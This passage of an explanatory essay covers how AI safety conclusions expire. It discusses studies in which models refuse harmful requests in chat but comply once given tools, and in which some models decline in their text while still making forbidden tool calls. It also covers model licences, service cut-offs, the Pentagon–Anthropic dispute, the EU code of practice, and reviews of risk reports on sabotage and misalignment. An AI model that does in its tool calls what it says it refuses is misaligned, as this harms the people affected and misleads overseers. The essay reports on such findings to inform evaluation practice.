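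### Chat tests and agents

Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, and most safety tests check whether they do so in chat. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested whether models still refuse when they have tools. They gave eight models that anyone can download the same harmful requests from a public test set, but varied the instructions and the available tools. The table gives the share of requests that five of the models refused.

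| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools available, told to answer in words | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

Refusals fell in all eight models, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points between the first setting and the last. Telling the models to behave like agents made little difference by itself. Refusals began to fall when tools became available, even though the researchers had told the models to answer in words. A buyer who saw only the chat results would think five of these models were about equally safe.

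The researchers could still tell from the models' internal activity whether a request was harmful, but when the models had tools, a request had to be considerably more harmful before they refused it. Part of the measured gap may come from the scoring, because a language model judged the chat answers, while in the tool settings the researchers checked for calls to particular functions.

Leading commercial models show a smaller gap in the same direction. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that accept both pictures and text, with and without simple tools such as zooming in. Every model's rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools, by 5.7 percentage points on average. The rate rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. A fake zoom tool that returned the original picture had almost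 the same effect as a real one, so the cause seems to be the use of tools rather than anything the tools found. Repeating the user's request just before the final answer reduced the failures.

A model can refuse a request in its text and still carry it out. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) ran six commercial and open models through 17,420 simulated tasks in fields such as finance and law. Even when the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised, there were 219 cases in which a model declined in its text but made the forbidden tool call anyway. Depending on how the instructions were worded, the share of runs without a forbidden call varied by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and by 57 for the most affected.

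Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts in matched versions for chat and for use with tools. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the tool version. The tool versions named specific tools, so the wording may explain part of the difference. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, largely because it seldom used its tools. It made a tool call on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so a later version that used tools more readily could do much worse.

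The software that connects a model to its tools can also change evaluation results. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models working alone with the same models inside programs for scientific research. For one model, a program called DrugAgent raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded within three attempts by 70 percentage points and lowered accuracy on hard science questions by 34 points. With other combinations of model and program, accuracy rose while safety got worse, so a team that checked only the quality of the science could miss the decline in safety.

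For a general-purpose model, the evaluated scope has to include the tools, instructions and surrounding software as well as the version. The railway company changed all three when it let the model pay refunds. The safety figures from these studies concern harmful requests, so the company would have to measure for itself how often the model would refund the wrong passenger by mistake.

### Use restrictions in licences

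A supplier that can't build limits into a model can write them into the licence. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) proposes behavioural use clauses, which let people copy and change a model only if they avoid certain uses. The clauses bind users because the owner could otherwise use its rights, such as copyright, to forbid copying altogether. A user who breaks a clause breaches a contract and may also infringe those rights.

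The restrictions must still apply after someone adapts the model and passes it on. The sample licence that Contractor and colleagues drafted therefore covers derived models, and anyone who distributes one must include the full licence. Some open-source licences use the same technique to keep software open. For models, it works only if each person who passes one on includes the licence.

Only the owner, or someone it appoints, can enforce the licence, normally by suing. A passenger harmed by a forbidden use usually has no claim under it. The owner must first discover the breach, which is hard when the model runs on somebody else's computers. Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that a volunteer developer is unlikely to win against a large corporation, and suggest that developers publicise breaches together and look for free legal help. But lawyers at large companies check licences before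 staff use new software, so a clause can deter some misuse without a lawsuit.

Contractor and colleagues also showed that a licence can limit a model's use to the conditions it was tested under. One of their examples is a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States, which forecasts very poorly elsewhere. Their draft clause forbids using it to predict the weather outside that region.

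Few real licences contain anything like this. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) examines 77 clauses from seven licences and finds that nearly all of them simply prohibit a particular use. Almost every licence prohibits discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. The railway company's refund agent does none of these things, so the company could put it into service without testing it and still comply.

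Standard prohibitions are popular because uses such as disinformation are unwelcome from any model, so a single text can serve thousands of models. Tested conditions, however, differ from model to model. If a supplier listed every combination of tools it had tested, its customers would soon be using new ones. A more practical clause would require customers to run their own test before giving a model a tool that can spend money or change records.

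Many models have no use restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) reports that 61.5% of models had an ordinary open-source licence, while 12.1% had a licence from the RAIL family, the most common kind with behavioural clauses. Well-known models without such clauses include Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi.

### How restrictions disappear

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked licences from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, to GitHub, where programmers publish software. They collected details of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models. They then searched GitHub for 9,112 popular models and found 136,375 projects whose code used at least one.

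The project's licence conflicted with the model's in 128,568 (35.5%) of 362,424 links between a model and a project. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence that restricts use, and the project had a permissive one that allows almost anything. Only 0.4% of projects using models with AI licences kept the restrictions.

The 35.5% depends on how the researchers defined a conflict. They counted an AI licence as broken if the project's licences did not carry its terms forward. When they applied the rules behind the European Commission's licensing tool, which mostly ignore AI licences, the figure was 3.2%. Many of the programs probably download the model from Hugging Face when someone runs them, in which case the model's own licence still applies to that person. But someone who reads only the project's licence won't learn about the model's restrictions.

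Carelessness seems a likelier cause than bad faith, because the researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts. Licence conflicts also arise when developers build one model from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models on Hugging Face, finds that licences tend to change from restrictive to permissive in derived models. Several of the most restrictive original licences are Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama licences, and both companies can afford to sue. The study suggests that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of being sued.

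### Cutting off a hosted service

A supplier has more control if the model or software runs on its own computers. It can see some of what customers do, and can cut them off without going to court. Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military in this way in 2025.

That August, journalists reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft was working with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft started a review and on 25 September disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions. Microsoft's evidence included the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology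 in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that the company told Israeli officials the unit had violated its terms of service. Lawfare quotes Microsoft's statement that it "is not in the business of facilitating the mass surveillance of civilians".

Microsoft could act within weeks, while the owner of a downloaded model would have had to sue a foreign army. But Microsoft's own monitoring hadn't uncovered the use. A cloud company knows how much storage a customer buys but may have little idea what it is for, because customers rightly expect the company not to read what they store. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records, not the military's files.

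Withdrawing a service also doesn't necessarily stop the activity it was used for. Israeli sources told reporters that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups wanted Microsoft to go further and suspend all business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military and government.

The US Department of Defense objected to Anthropic's limits on the use of its Claude models before any reported breach of them. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Its terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused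 on 26 February.

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The department argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, for example if a model shut down unexpectedly. Its supporters can add that an elected government rather than a company should decide which lawful methods the military uses. Anthropic replied that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. The company also said the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

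The courts have so far split, because Hegseth relied on two different laws. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full appeals court to review the decision.

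Anthropic kept its terms but lost the customer, which can look for another supplier with fewer restrictions. A supplier's ability to impose limits depends on how much the customer needs that particular product. A government can also make refusal expensive, and Anthropic says the designations have cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

The company objects to autonomous weapons over reliability, which better test results could in principle resolve, but it would object to mass surveillance even if the model never made a mistake. Neither of its restrictions, nor Microsoft's rule, specifies which version of the product, tools or instructions customers may use for other purposes.

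### Evaluation reports that state their own limits

An evaluation report can partly fill this gap by stating when its conclusion stops applying. Unlike a model card, it would describe the system in use. For the refund agent, a report might record that the railway company tested one model version in May 2026, with fixed instructions and two tools, for refunds of up to €50 in English and French. The result would expire after six months. The company would have to test again sooner if it changed the model version, added a tool or a language, or raised the refund limit, or if staff had to reverse more than 2% of refunds in a month.

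The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a similar commitment for companies with the most advanced models. Its safety and security chapter covers risks on the scale of large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. A company that signs it writes a model report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

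The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has seriously undermined the explanation. The code's examples include new tools, further training, a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems, and developments that weaken the external validity of the tests. If the company plans the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before release. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

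These are good re-evaluation triggers, and they would cover a switch from chat to agents. But a supplier can act on a change of use only if it knows about it. The supplier of a hosted model can look for new patterns in its records, while the supplier of a downloadable one may learn of the change from the news or not at all. The code also puts no duty on the railway company, and its drafters expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

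The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused in 2025. The duties behind it are mandatory and have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Conclusions that depend on what a model can't do

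Some safety conclusions stop applying even if nobody changes how the system is used. Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and in 2025 it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. It extended this conclusion to later models only within a stated scope, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

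Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on which models and dates it covers and on how it could be wrong. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) was low as of July 2026. It listed as one limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mostly for a different reason than the report gave. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review for METR was fairly light and relied only on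 Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers said they had changed none of their conclusions.

How long the conclusion holds depends on the reason for it. Strong safeguards might still contain a somewhat better model. But if the models are safe only because they can't do enough damage, every improvement weakens the argument, much as Command R would have become more dangerous by using its tools more often. The review appeared on 20 October, and the models it discussed dated from mid-July, more than three months earlier.

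A second review covered the risk that AI takes over much of AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's August report also includes an updated threshold for this kind of research. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but the threshold constrains the company less if the company can change it.

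A simple calculation gives a conclusion of this kind an expiry date. If a capability doubles at a steady rate, then:

time left = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ current level)

Suppose a model can complete tasks that take an expert 20 hours, and its developer thinks the danger begins at 80 hours, which is two doublings away. If the capability doubles every four months, the conclusion that the developer's models are below the danger level holds for eight months, and an update after six would arrive in time. If it doubles every two months, the conclusion holds for only four months, and the same update would be too late. The developer could also require a new assessment as soon as any of its models reaches 40 hours, which would leave one doubling before the danger level at either speed.

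A capability trigger works only if the capability can be measured. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once models complete nearly every task in a test, the test can't measure how much better the next model is, and a trigger based on it may never go off. An evaluation report on a fast-improving model should therefore have an expiry date as well as a capability trigger.
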